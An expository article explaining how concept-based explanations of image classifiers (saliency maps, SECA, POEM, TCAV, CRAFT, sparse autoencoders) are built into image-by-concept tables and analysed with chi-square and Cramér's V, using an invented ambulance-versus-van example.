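# Statistical tests, association rules and decision trees for interpreting concept-based explanations of image classifiers

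## From an image classifier to a table of concepts

In explainable artificial intelligence, concept-based explanations describe an image classifier's behaviour using visual properties that people can name, such as a stripe, long hair or a snowy background. A list of these properties does not show how each one relates to the classifier's decisions. Researchers therefore put the properties in a table with one row per image and analyse it using statistical tests, association rules (if-then statements about what occurs together) and decision trees.

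### What a classifier outputs

An image classifier assigns a digital image to one class, or sometimes several, from a fixed list. The classifier receives the image as grids of numbers that give the intensity of three primary colours at each pixel. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which transform those numbers layer by layer. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) divides the network into a feature extractor, which turns the image into an internal representation, and a classifier head, which turns that representation into a prediction.

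The head produces one raw score per class. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, write the scores for an image x as f(x) and convert them into probabilities with the softmax function, which for class c gives

p_c(x) = exp(f_c(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x)),

where the sum runs over all classes. A photo with raw scores of 2.0 for ambulance and 0.5 for van gets probabilities of about 0.82 and 0.18. The prediction is the class with the highest probability, here ambulance. Some networks can report several classes at once. In the one that Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) studied in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, a photo may contain both a horse and a train, so each class has its own score between 0 and 1 and counts as detected when that score passes a threshold.

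This output doesn't show what in the image led to the score. The same 0.82 could come from a network that responds to the flashing light on the roof or from one that responds to hospital car parks.

### Heatmaps and patches

A saliency map marks the pixels that most affected the classifier's output for one image, usually as a coloured overlay or heatmap. One common method computes the value at pixel (a, b) as the derivative ∂h_k(x)/∂x_{a,b}, the rate at which the raw score h_k for class k changes with that pixel (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017, *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*). Other methods cover parts of the image and record how the output changes, or trace the score back through the layers to the pixels.

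Alqaraawi and colleagues show how such a map can be useful. In a photo of a train that the network recognised correctly, their map highlighted the rails underneath. In a photo where the network wrongly detected a train, it highlighted something that looked like a rail. Someone who sees both maps may well conjecture that the network has learned to detect rails, but they have to infer this themselves from only two images.

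The main trouble with using heatmaps to explain a whole class is that each one covers a single image. Kim and colleagues point out that people therefore have to assess the pictures one by one before they can conclude anything about the class. In their example, two cat photos each have a heatmap, and the ears are brighter on one map than on the other. Neither map shows how much ears matter to the class "cat", and it is not obvious how to combine them.

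Kim and colleagues also tested whether people could tell from saliency maps what a network had relied on. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. Deleting the captions gave a rough ground truth, because a network that stayed accurate without them had relied on the picture. Fifty crowd workers looked at images with their saliency maps and rated how important the picture and the caption had been to the network. They correctly identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Workers were very confident in their wrong answers about as often as in their right ones.

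The results of the later study by Alqaraawi and colleagues were slightly more favourable to saliency maps. Sixty-four people with a technical background predicted whether the network would recognise a cat or a horse in 14 new photos. For each photo, they first saw 12 similar examples and whether the network had classified each one correctly, and half the participants also saw saliency maps for those examples. Participants with maps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time and those without 55.1%, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). The maps clearly changed what people noticed. Visible features, such as legs or an outline, made up 83.9% of the features people named when they had maps and 54.6% when they did not. But noticing these features did little to help people predict the network's mistakes. Across all groups, predictions were right for 79.4% of the photos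 in which the network correctly found the animal, 46.9% of its false detections and 36.7% of its misses. The study used one network, one kind of saliency map, two classes and photos of moderate difficulty, so the percentages may not apply to other settings.

Heatmaps cannot show some properties, such as contrast and brightness, because these belong to the whole image rather than to particular pixels. Alqaraawi and colleagues suspect that heatmaps may even draw attention away from these properties.

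Image patches go further than heatmaps because they gather material from many images. ACE, introduced in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), cuts images into segments, groups segments that the network treats as similar, and shows each group to the user as one candidate concept. The user still has to work out what the patches have in common. In *What do You Mean?* (2021), Balayn, Soilis and colleagues ran ACE on a classifier of sharks, lobsters and tench (a freshwater fish) and got a group containing grey water, a grey shark fin and a grey shark stomach. The shared element could be the colour grey or parts of a shark. On a vehicle classifier, another group could equally be read as a light-grey car side, the sky or the road. Balayn and colleagues were promoting a rival method and judged for themselves which groups were recognisable, so their overall verdict on ACE calls for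 some caution. But the shark patches are ambiguous no matter who judges them, and an engineer would need to know which interpretation is right before changing the training photos.

### What counts as a concept

The remedy is to explain the classifier using named concepts. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) starts from the observation that people reason by grouping similar examples, whereas pixel weights show only which parts of one image matter. Here, a concept is a visual property that a person can name, such as an object, a part, a colour or a texture. It can also be a property of the whole scene, such as "sunny", so concepts can capture some of what heatmaps leave out.

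Researchers do not agree on how to define a concept. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* says that a precise definition "is not easy" and instead lists three desirable properties. Examples of a concept should be meaningful on their own, and different people should attach similar meanings to them. The examples should be coherent, meaning that they look alike and differ from examples of other concepts. The concept should also be important, meaning that correct predictions of the class depend on its presence. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, quote a survey that also makes importance for the model's decisions part of the definition, but by default they use a looser one, in which a concept is roughly anything that natural language can describe.

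The looser definition is better here because if a concept must be important to the classifier, "blue sky" counts as one only when the classifier depends on it, and nobody knows whether it does until the analysis is over. It seems wiser to include blue sky as a candidate and use the data to measure its importance.

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, define a concept as a function c from images to the interval [0, 1], where 0 means absent, 1 means present and values in between allow for degrees. The concept "wheels", for example, assigns an image a number that may help explain why the network classifies it as a vehicle. A related quantity, the concept activation, indicates how strongly the concept is present in the classifier's processing of one image, either as a number or as a yes or no. The two can differ,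 for example when a photo contains a clearly visible stripe that has no effect on the network's output.

Elisha and colleagues observe that concept methods name the evidence for a classification without showing where it is in the image, whereas saliency methods highlight the location but don't identify what is there. *SketchXplain* (2026) also criticizes concepts that have no visible link to the image. Both works try to combine the two kinds of explanation. Methods that work from a table mostly accept the loss of location because named concepts can be counted across images.

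### Three steps

*POEM* (Dadvar, Golab and Srivastava, 2023) breaks the work into three steps. The running example is a network that sorts photos of rooms into living rooms and bedrooms, and the system explains the network with patterns such as "if sofa then living room".

The first step, concept identification, finds the concepts that the network has learned to detect. Concept attribution then links each image to the concepts that contributed to its prediction. The last step, pattern mining, summarises how the concepts relate to the predictions across all the images. Any method for this step is a readout, meaning that it turns a table into statements a person can read.

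Attribution is the easiest step to skip. Dadvar and colleagues require both that the photo contains a sofa and that the sofa's part of the image contributed to the prediction. Without the second condition, "if sofa then living room" could reflect only that living rooms often contain sofas, not that the classifier uses them. SECA, the system of Balayn and colleagues, also links concepts to the prediction, but in a different order. It first computes saliency maps and then asks people to name what lies in the highlighted areas, so a concept enters the analysis only if somebody saw it in a region that mattered to the output.

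### The image-by-concept table

The first two steps produce the image-by-concept table. It has one row per image, one column per concept and a last column for the class that the classifier predicted. In the terms of Kůr and colleagues, each concept column lists the values of one function c over all the images. Both POEM and SECA keep to ones and zeros. Here are four invented rows for a classifier that separates ambulances from vans:

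| Image | Stripe | Light | Blue sky | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ambulance |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | van |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | van |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ambulance |

Each row explains a single prediction, which the literature calls a local explanation. The readout uses all the rows together and is meant to give a global explanation.

Turning an image into a row loses information, and the choice of columns determines how much. Lee and colleagues point out that an image can score 1 on both "fluffy" and "ear" without showing a fluffy ear, as when a dog with smooth ears lies on a fluffy rug. Balayn and colleagues address this by adding columns for combinations, so the table has a column for "short black hair" as well as for "hair", "short" and "black". One can then check whether ambulance predictions are associated with a cross, an orange cross, or anything orange.

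The last column holds the classifier's predictions, not the true labels, because the aim is to explain what the classifier did, including its mistakes. Even if image 2 actually shows an ambulance, its entry remains "van". With the true labels in that column, the readout would describe the dataset. It might show that ambulances in these photos tend to have stripes, and if the concept columns record only what is visible, it would show the same for a classifier that guessed at random.

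The difference is easy to miss because the two versions of the column differ only where the classifier errs. If the classifier makes no errors, they are identical, and only the concept columns can hold anything specific to the classifier, which is another reason for careful attribution. Balayn and colleagues, for example, deliberately trained some of their models on biased photos and took a training accuracy close to 1 as a sign that the models had picked up the bias. On those training photos, predicted and true labels nearly coincide. Even the correct last column therefore does not guarantee faithfulness, meaning that a pattern in the table shows what the classifier actually uses.

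Dadvar and colleagues leave the true labels out of the table and use them after finding the patterns. They compare the labels with each pattern to find images that fit it but carry a different label, such as a photo with a sofa that the network classifies as a living room and the dataset labels as a bedroom. Some of these mismatches are errors by the network, and others are errors in the dataset.

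### Validation and exploration

People use such a table for two purposes, which Balayn and colleagues call validation and exploration. In validation, a developer or auditor already has a hypothesis to test. They might check whether the model recognises ambulances by the red cross and the flashing light or by the blue sky behind them. In exploration, the developer has no hypothesis and wants to learn which concepts go with which predictions.

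Earlier methods tended to serve either validation or exploration better. TCAV, by Kim and colleagues, suits validation because the user chooses a concept and supplies example images of it. ACE suits exploration because it proposes candidate concepts automatically. A table can serve both purposes. For validation, the auditor combines existing columns into a new one with AND, OR and NOT. For example, one query in *What do You Mean?* is for an orange stripe and a light but no chassis. The auditor can answer it without new images if annotators have already recorded those three concepts.

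Exploring the same table means searching through many combinations of concepts. For a task that classified pedestrians by gender, Balayn and colleagues had 78 visual elements and 300 annotated images. The 78 columns make 3,003 possible pairs, about ten times as many as there are rows, and some of those pairs will correlate with the predictions by chance. A pair found this way is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if someone had named it beforehand.

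### An invented example: 200 vehicle images

The same small example illustrates all the methods that follow. Its theme comes from the ambulance and van task of Balayn and colleagues, but the numbers are invented. A classifier has predicted "ambulance" (A) for 100 of 200 vehicle photos and "van" (V) for the other 100. The table has three concept columns: a coloured stripe along the side, a flashing light, and blue sky in the background. For stripe and light, the images divide as follows.

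| Concepts in the image | Predicted A | Predicted V |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe and light | 60 | 0 |
| Stripe only | 15 | 25 |
| Light only | 5 | 15 |
| Neither | 20 | 60 |
| All images | 100 | 100 |

"Stripe only" means a stripe without a light, with or without blue sky. Blue sky appears in 45 of the images predicted A and 55 of those predicted V. The example does not give the number of these images in each of the four rows above, so it supports statements about blue sky alone, or about stripes and lights together, but not about stripes and blue sky together.

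## Finding concepts and measuring their activation in each image

In the ambulance example, the columns for stripe, light and blue sky were given. With a real classifier, someone has to choose the concepts and find a value for each one in every image. Researchers have done this by asking people to label parts of the images, by matching parts of the network to labelled objects, by learning a concept from example pictures, and by letting an algorithm group the network's internal activations. No readout can recover a concept that has no column, and errors in a column's values carry over into every readout.

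### Asking people to name what a heatmap highlights

SECA starts from a trained classifier and a random sample of its images. Balayn and colleagues compute a saliency map for each image with SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to several copies of the image and averages their gradient maps. Averaging removes some of the scattered, irrelevant pixels that plain gradient maps tend to highlight.

Annotators then look at the image together with its map. They draw a box around each highlighted thing they recognise and type one-word names for the object or part and for its attributes, such as colour or texture. For example, they label a highlighted blue cross on an ambulance as "cross" with the attribute "blue". Annotating only the highlighted areas also reduces their work.

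Annotators choose their own words, so the same thing gets several names. SECA corrects the spelling and turns each term into a word embedding, a list of numbers that places words with similar uses close together. A clustering algorithm then merges nearby terms, such as "tooth" with "teeth" and "belly" with "stomach", and names each cluster after the term closest to its centre. The embeddings carry no information about the picture, so the algorithm grouped a lobster's "antenna" with words for network equipment. It also merged "hand", "fingers" and "thumb", which an analyst may want to keep apart. In the finished table, each concept's column holds 1 if annotators reported it in a highlighted area of the image and 0 otherwise.

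Errors in the saliency maps carry over into this table. To test SECA, Balayn and colleagues stamped dates, times and city names onto pedestrian photos so that the text revealed the gender label. In one of these datasets, "coat" was weakly associated with the prediction. Coats happened to be next to the stamped text, and annotators recorded a coat in 13% of the female images and 2% of the male ones.

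*Global Interpretation of Image Classification Models via SEmantic Feature Analysis (SEFA)* (Soilis, 2020), a master's thesis on an earlier version of the method, describes a subtler failure. The female photos carried a date, and the male photos carried a date and a time. The maps highlighted the hours and minutes on the male photos, but on the female photos they often missed the date and seemed to highlight the spot where the time would have been. Soilis concluded that the network had probably learned to check whether a time was there. Annotators can't box something that is absent, so the evidence for the female class had no column until Soilis added "NOT hour" and "NOT minute".

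### What the annotation costs

Balayn and colleagues also measured how many images people need to annotate. For each task, they annotated 800 images, used the results from 400 as the reference, and repeated the analysis with 20 to 400 of the others. They compared the concepts found and each concept's Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (no association with the predicted class) to 1 (perfect association).

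On the fish task, 300 images were enough to recover nearly all the concepts with a V above 0.2, and 200 were enough to recover at least 90% of them. For concepts with a V above 0.4, 100 images were enough. The average error in V fell from 0.2 with 20 images to 0.026 with 300. Most concepts that appeared wrongly had a V below 0.2, so the team ignored all concepts below that value. The gender and vehicle tasks gave similar curves.

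Since the reference came from the same method, the study shows only that 300 images give a stable answer, which may still be incorrect. All three tasks had only two or three classes, and Balayn and colleagues expect that tasks with many more classes would need more images.

The level of detail of the labels is a separate choice. When the annotators used coarse labels for the fish images, the top concepts were "lobster", "tench" and "shark", which are accurate but do little to help someone repair the training data. Labels for parts and surroundings gave concepts for lobster claws, blue water and human body parts. The finest labels showed that the face was the body part most associated with tench, which often appear in the photos with the people who caught them.

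In those experiments the researchers annotated the images themselves. They also hired crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with three workers per image. Each worker took 28 minutes on average to annotate ten images, so 300 images need about 42 hours of work. For the fish images, at the finest level of detail, about half of the concepts obtained from the crowd matched one of the researchers' concepts (a precision of 0.48), and they covered about three fifths of the researchers' concepts (a recall of 0.61).

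Balayn and colleagues attribute much of the gap to differences in vocabulary. The researchers wrote "shellfish" and "sauce" where workers wrote "oyster", "shrimp", "soup" or "liquid", and the automatic comparison counted these as misses. Workers also distinguished a shark's dorsal fin from its caudal fin, while the researchers wrote only "fin", so a more precise answer could lower the score.

This explanation is plausible, but the scores do not confirm it. When the researchers merged their own terms into the coarsest categories, recall rose to 1.0 but precision reached only 0.57, and the average error in V grew from 0.18 to 0.40. They did not merge the crowd's narrower terms, so the two vocabularies still did not match. Their conclusion that crowd workers give results of similar correctness rests mainly on reading the word lists. Matching the synonyms by hand and scoring the crowd again would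 have made it more convincing.

### Matching filters to objects

Another approach is to look for concepts inside the network. Convolutional networks, the dominant image classifiers when these methods appeared, contain many filters. Each filter produces an activation map, a grid of numbers that are high where the filter responds to something in the image. Network Dissection (2017) tries to name what each filter responds to. As Dadvar and colleagues describe it, the original version runs the network on a separate set of images already labeled for a fixed list of concepts, then checks which concept coincides best with each filter's high values.

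A filter counts as highly active wherever its value exceeds 99% of its values over all the images. For filter k and concept c, the overlap is the intersection over union,

IoU(k, c) = Σ_x |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ_x |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|,

where M_k(x) is the set of pixels in image x at which the filter is highly active, L_c(x) is the set of pixels showing the concept, and the sums run over all images. The filter takes the name of the concept with the highest value, unless that value is below 0.04, in which case it gets no name.

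A threshold of 0.04 is lenient. Suppose a filter is highly active on 10,000 pixels in total, beds cover 40,000 pixels, and the two regions overlap on 2,000. The union is 48,000 pixels and the IoU is about 0.042, so the filter can be labeled "bed" even though 80% of its highly active pixels lie outside any bed.

POEM uses the same threshold but a better set of images, namely the ones the classifier has to classify. A pretrained segmentation network, UPerNet, outlines the objects, parts, materials and colours in these images, so a filter can only be named after something that occurs in them.

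Naming the filters does not yet fill the table. POEM enters a 1 for a concept in an image only if the segmentation finds the concept there, a filter with that name contributed to the prediction, and the concept covers at least half of the area where the filter contributed. To measure the contribution, POEM multiplies the activation map A_k by the gradient of the predicted class's score f_p,

S_k(x) = ReLU(A_k(x) ⊙ ∂f_p(x)/∂A_k(x)),

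where ⊙ means multiplication position by position and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A position counts as important if its value is in the top 5% for that image across all filters.

Dadvar and colleagues then discard concepts that they could attribute to fewer than 1% of the images, and keep the ten that individually carry the most information about the prediction. This keeps the later rule mining fast, but it may discard a concept that matters only in combination with another. Because the ten concepts were chosen for their association with the prediction, a statistical test on the same images will also overstate that association.

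The team compared POEM with CNN2DT, an earlier system that feeds the original Network Dissection labels into a decision tree. They could not get CNN2DT's code, so they wrote their own version. One test used a network that separates kitchens, bedrooms and living rooms, and the other used one that separates coffee shops from restaurants. With POEM, the concept attributed to a filter covered on average 0.67 of the filter's important area in the first test and 0.75 in the second, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 for their version of CNN2DT.

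These figures exaggerate POEM's advantage, because POEM only attributes a concept when the coverage is at least 0.5, so its average could not be lower than that. All of POEM's concepts occurred in the images, compared with 63% and 77% for the other system, but this comparison also exaggerates its advantage, since POEM only attributes concepts that the segmentation has already found.

The example images are better evidence. The CNN2DT version attributed "bus" to photos of rooms with no bus, and "toilet" to coffee-shop photos, some of which showed a cup. Dadvar and colleagues suggest that the filter responded to cups because a cup of coffee resembles a toilet bowl with water in it. POEM's list for the same task included "sea", and the photos did show the sea behind outdoor tables.

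POEM names filters on the assumption that each one responds to a single concept. Dadvar and colleagues acknowledge later evidence that some filters respond to several concepts and that several filters may represent one concept together. A filter that responds to both cups and toilets gets only one of those names. The method also can't name anything outside the segmentation network's vocabulary. It was built for convolutional networks, and its 2023 description left transformers, another common type of image model, for future work.

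### Learning a concept from example pictures

Concept activation vectors, which Kim and colleagues introduced along with TCAV, avoid the fixed vocabulary. Besides the example images of the concept, the user supplies some without it. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, give a compact account of the mathematics. They write the feature extractor as g, the internal representation of image x as h = g(x), and the classifier head, which here outputs class probabilities, as l. A linear probe is a simple classifier, trained on the example pictures, that separates the two sets of representations with a flat boundary:

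w_c · h + b_c > 0 for pictures with the concept,
w_c · h + b_c < 0 for pictures without it.

The vector w_c is the concept activation vector. It is perpendicular to the boundary and points to the side where the concept is present. Projecting an image's representation onto it gives a number for the table,

a_c(x) = (w_c · g(x) + b_c) / ‖w_c‖,

which is the signed distance from the boundary. A positive value means that the probe places the image on the side with the concept.

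The same vector answers a second question, namely whether more of the concept would make a given class more probable. For class k this is the directional derivative

S_{c,k}(x) = w_c · ∇_h l_k(g(x)),

the rate at which the class's probability changes as the representation moves in the direction of w_c. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which this number is positive.

The projection and the directional derivative can disagree. For example, a two-component representation h = (2, 1), a stripe vector w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −1 give a projection of 1.2 + 0.8 − 1 = 1, so the stripe is present. If the gradient of the ambulance probability at that point is (0.5, −0.5), the directional derivative is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, and slightly more stripe would make "ambulance" less probable. A table of projections records what the network represents, including concepts that its head may not use.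 POEM's second condition is meant to catch such cases, and a table built from concept vectors needs an equivalent check.

Collecting the example pictures takes a lot of work. Balayn and colleagues say each concept requires 50 to 150 of them. Combinations are even harder, since a user who wants to test "cross but no sky" has to find pictures of ambulances with a cross visible and no sky.

A more basic objection is that a flat boundary may not exist. Crabbé and van der Schaar imagine a network that classifies tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Training it to separate the four animals doesn't force the striped ones onto the same side of a plane. Tigers and zebras can form two clusters in opposite corners, with lions and cows in the other two. The network then represents stripes clearly, but a linear probe fails to separate the striped animals from the others.

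Their alternative, the concept activation region, allows for several clusters. It uses a kernel κ(h, h′), a function that is larger the closer two representations are, and defines the concept density at h as

ρ_c(h) = (1/N) Σ_n κ(h, h_n⁺) − (1/N) Σ_n κ(h, h_n⁻),

where the h_n⁺ are the representations of the N examples with the concept and the h_n⁻ those of the N examples without it. The density is positive where examples with the concept predominate. Computing it over every example is slow for large sets, so in practice they train a support vector classifier, which uses a subset of the examples to draw a curved boundary. Its output is already a yes or a no, so it can go directly into the table.

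Crabbé and van der Schaar report that these regions describe the location of concepts more accurately than flat boundaries do, and that the resulting class scores agree better with human annotations. But a curved boundary can more easily overfit a small set of examples. Their score for a class is the share of its images that fall inside the region. The calculation doesn't use the head l, so the score shows how many of the class's images the network represents as striped, but not whether the stripes affect the prediction.

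### Letting an algorithm find the concepts

All of these methods need someone to supply concept names or examples. ACE was an early attempt to remove that requirement. It divides the images of one class into segments, enlarges each segment to the network's input size, fills the empty space around it with a uniform value, and clusters the segments by their activations. It then discards outliers, such as clusters whose segments all come from one image, and ranks the remaining clusters by their TCAV scores.

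*CRAFT* (2023) criticises this procedure because the filled-in background can distort the activations, each segment can belong to only one cluster, and the user has to pick the network layer in advance. Balayn and colleagues found that ACE's clusters mostly captured colours. On the gender task, one of its concepts was grey, which appeared in 59% of the female images and 68% of the male images according to their own annotations. The concept therefore does little to explain how the network distinguishes the two.

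CRAFT replaces the segments with ordinary rectangular crops and the clustering with non-negative matrix factorisation. It stacks the activations of all the crops into a matrix A, one row per crop, and looks for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to it:

minimise ‖A − U Wᵀ‖² with every entry of U and W at least 0.

Each column of W is a concept, expressed as a pattern of activations. Each row of U gives the amount of each concept in one crop. If the concepts are (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1), a crop with activations (4, 3, 3) contains two units of the first and one unit of the second. For a new image, CRAFT keeps W fixed and solves for the coefficients, which become that image's row in the table. Because no entry of U or W can be negative, concepts can only be added together, and a crop can contain several at once.

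When a concept is a mixture, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which the concept is strongest and repeats the factorisation at an earlier layer, which may divide it into clearer parts. CRAFT also drops the directional derivative, on the grounds that gradients in neural networks are noisy and get noisier further from the output. Instead it randomly changes the concept coefficients, rebuilds the activations from them, and passes the rebuilt activations through the rest of the network. It measures a concept's importance by its total Sobol index, which is the share of the variation in the output that involves that concept, alone or in combination with others. This comes closer to showing that the network uses a concept, because it changes the concept and observes the effect. However, the factorisation is generally not unique, so the same activations can produce a different set of columns.

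Sparse autoencoders are a more recent way to decompose activations. Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, train one on CLIP, a large model that learned to match images with text. CLIP divides an image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers z. The autoencoder expands this list to many times its length and then reconstructs the original from it:

f(z) = ReLU(W_encᵀ z), ẑ = W_decᵀ f(z).

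Training minimises ‖z − ẑ‖² plus a penalty on the total size of the entries of f(z), which drives most of them to zero. Each entry that remains active tends to respond to one recognisable concept. Averaging that entry over all the patches gives the concept's activation for the whole image.

Choi and Lim tested these activations on six labelled datasets. For each labelled attribute, such as a texture or a facial feature, they picked the best-matching entry and a threshold for counting the attribute as present. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.72. Two methods that generate a caption and then ask a language model whether it implies the attribute scored 0.43 and 0.58. Scores by concept type ranged from 0.83 for objects down to 0.57 for textures and 0.55 for emotions. They used the labels to choose the entries and thresholds, so the 0.72 shows that suitable entries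 exist, but someone without labels would still have to find them.

A bigger problem for explaining a particular classifier is that Choi and Lim, who set out to describe datasets, take their activations from CLIP, whatever classifier is under examination. A table built this way can show that a classifier's ambulance predictions go with images in which CLIP represents a stripe, but not that the classifier itself represents the stripe. Getting closer to that would require training the autoencoder on the classifier's own activations. CLIP is also prone to predicting concepts that are absent from an image and missing ones that are there, according to Kazmierczak et al. (2026) in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*.

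### How far multimodal models can name regions

Concepts found by an algorithm have no names. Choi and Lim gave GPT-4o, which accepts both images and text, the images that activated each entry most strongly and had it write a short description. The same kind of model could do the naming that SECA left to people.

In 2021, Balayn and colleagues had good reason to rule out automation. The segmentation network they tried, DeepLabv3, outlined an ambulance as a single object and labelled it a bus, without labelling its stripes or lights. It also outlined each pedestrian as a single shape. The segmentation network POEM used in 2023 could label some parts and materials, but only those it was trained on.

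In *Low-cost concept-based localized explanations*, Fernández-Gutiérrez, Bello and colleagues (2026) tested four openly available multimodal models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Without any training for the task, each model had to name what was in a cropped region of an image with a single word. For most datasets, the model chose from a list of allowed labels. One dataset had about 3,000 labels, too many for the prompt, so the model answered freely and a text-embedding program matched its word to the closest label. For whole objects, the models' answers exactly matched the dataset's labels in 62% to 88% of cases.

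The four models were worse at naming parts. In a preliminary trial with 500 images and 7,847 parts, the largest model named 44.2% of the parts correctly from tight crops and 51% after the researchers enlarged the crops to 512 by 512 pixels. Accuracy on parts is more relevant to concept-based explanations, since many of the concepts SECA found were parts, such as a claw, a chassis or a neck.

Exact matching is strict because it penalises synonyms, much as the comparison with crowd workers did. But the test was also easy in some ways, because the models received regions taken from the datasets' own annotations, whereas the highlighted areas of a saliency map are often ragged and cover pieces of several things. Larger models, which the study did not include, may well do better. These results suggest letting a model propose names and having a person check them, especially the names of parts.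 This would reduce the 42 hours of crowd work, although none of these studies measured by how much.

### Turning a number into a yes or no

Most of these methods produce a number for each concept, while POEM and SECA keep only a 1 or a 0. Binary values are easy to count, but the result depends on the threshold. Suppose the stripe activation is 0.9 in every image predicted as an ambulance and 0.6 in every image predicted as a van. A threshold of 0.5 gives every image a 1, so the association between stripes and the predicted class disappears, while a threshold of 0.75 separates the two classes perfectly.

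Using the same threshold for every column would also be a mistake when activations are averages over an image. In ConceptScope's grid of roughly 256 patches, a flashing light with an activation of 5 in two patches averages about 0.04, while a blue sky with an activation of 1 in a hundred patches averages about 0.39. A threshold of 0.1 would count the sky as present and the light as absent. Setting the threshold at a percentile of each column adjusts for scale, but it fixes in advance how often a concept counts as present. Under Network Dissection's rule, for example, every filter counts as highly active at about 1% of positions, whether it responds to something common or rare.

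Soilis tested what SECA loses by keeping only ones and zeros in its table. In the numerical version, each entry was the average saliency of the pixels inside the concept's box. Soilis measured association with the predicted class using the point-biserial correlation, which relates a number to a two-way category. When the column contains only ones and zeros and there are two classes, the absolute value of this correlation is essentially the same as Cramér's V, so the two versions are fairly comparable.

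On the gender task, the numerical and yes-or-no tables gave the same top ten concepts with almost the same scores. The highlighted areas were compact, and pixels were highlighted either strongly or hardly at all, so a 1 in the yes-or-no table already captured most of the information. On the vehicle task, only seven of the top ten concepts agreed, and their order changed. The same was true when Soilis compared only lobsters and sharks. "Shark mouth" did not make the top ten in the yes-or-no table but came third in the numerical one, probably because the mouth is visible in fewer images but is strongly highlighted in the saliency map when it is visible.

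The yes-or-no and numerical tables can contradict each other, as one concept from the vehicle task shows. Annotators marked both a window and the vehicle's side in 61% of the ambulance images and 31% of the van images. In the yes-or-no table, this combination had a V of 0.29, above the cut-off of 0.2. In the numerical table, its average saliency was 0.039 for ambulances and 0.027 for vans, which was not a statistically significant difference. Dividing each average by the share of images that contain the combination gives about 0.064 for ambulances and 0.087 for vans. The combination was therefore more common in ambulance images but more salient in the van images that had it, and these two effects largely cancelled out in the overall averages.

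The numerical answer is not necessarily the right one, because it partly reflects how carefully people drew the boxes. A box that includes many pixels outside the highlighted area gets a low average, and a small box gets a high one more easily. Precise boxes also take longer to draw. Where saliency maps are compact, the extra work brings almost no benefit. Where they are diffuse, it is worth computing both versions and being suspicious of any concept that matters in only one of them.

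## Typicality: how strongly a concept goes with a class

Each row of the table gives the concept activations for one image. Typicality is the strength of the association between a concept and a predicted class across many images, so it describes a whole column. A high typicality for stripes and ambulances therefore does not show whether the stripe mattered in any particular photo.

### A term from the psychology of concepts

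Balayn and colleagues take the term "typicality" from Diederik Aerts's *Quantum Theory and Human Perception of the Macro-World* (2014). In this research, a concept such as "ambulance" has observable properties, such as a cross. Researchers usually measure how typical a property is by asking people to rate it on a numbered scale. *Concepts and Their Dynamics* (2012) adds that typicality depends on both a concept's characteristic features and memorable examples.

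SECA applies the idea to a classifier. The predicted class replaces the concept "ambulance", the columns of the table replace its properties, and a statistic replaces the ratings. SECA's typicality is closer to distinctiveness, and it depends on the other classes in the table. Most people would probably call wheels very typical of an ambulance, but in a table of ambulances and vans the wheel column gets a score near zero because vans have wheels too.

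### From counts to Cramér's V

The score starts from the chi-square statistic, which compares the observed counts with the counts one would expect if the concept and the prediction were unrelated. For concept value i (present or absent) and predicted class j,

E_ij = (row total i × column total j) / N, χ² = Σ_ij (O_ij − E_ij)² / E_ij,

where O_ij is the observed count, E_ij the expected count and N the number of images. In the invented vehicle example, 80 of the 200 images contain a flashing light. Half of all the images have the prediction "ambulance", so if lights were irrelevant, about 40 of those 80 would have it too. The expected counts are in brackets:

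| | Predicted A | Predicted V | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 65 (40) | 15 (40) | 80 |
| No light | 35 (60) | 85 (60) | 120 |

Every cell is off by 25, so χ² = 625/40 + 625/40 + 625/60 + 625/60 ≈ 52.1.

Chi-square is a poor measure of strength because it grows with the number of images. If every count in the table doubled, χ² would double as well, although lights would be no more typical of ambulances than before. Cramér's V removes this effect by dividing by N. *Biased Heritage* (2025), which uses V to measure how far demographic groups and labels go together in facial-expression datasets, gives the general formula:

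V = √( (χ²/N) / min(r − 1, k − 1) ),

where r and k are the numbers of rows and columns. A yes-or-no concept has two rows, so the minimum is 1 and V = √(χ²/N), no matter how many classes there are. For the light, V = √(52.1/200) ≈ 0.51. The same calculation gives the other values:

| Concept | Images predicted A | Images predicted V | χ² | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe | 75 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 50 | 0.50 |
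| Light | 65 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 52.1 | 0.51 |
| Stripe AND light | 60 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 85.7 | 0.65 |
| Blue sky | 45 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 2 | 0.10 |

SECA calculates V only for concepts that first pass a significance test, with a p-value below 0.05.

### Columns for NOT and AND

SECA created the "stripe AND light" column, which has the highest V in the table, by combining two annotated concepts. For each concept that passes the first test, SECA adds a NOT column, which swaps the ones and zeros. For each pair of passing concepts, it adds an AND column, which holds 1 only where both concepts do. It then tests the new columns in the same way. Balayn and colleagues do not combine more than two concepts.

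A combination of concepts can go with a different class than one of its concepts does on its own. Stripes go with ambulances, but "stripe AND NOT light" goes weakly with vans (V ≈ 0.13), occurring in 15 of the images predicted to be ambulances and 25 of those predicted to be vans. Balayn and colleagues found the same reversal on their real vehicle task, where having stripes but no light went with "van" at a V of 0.44.

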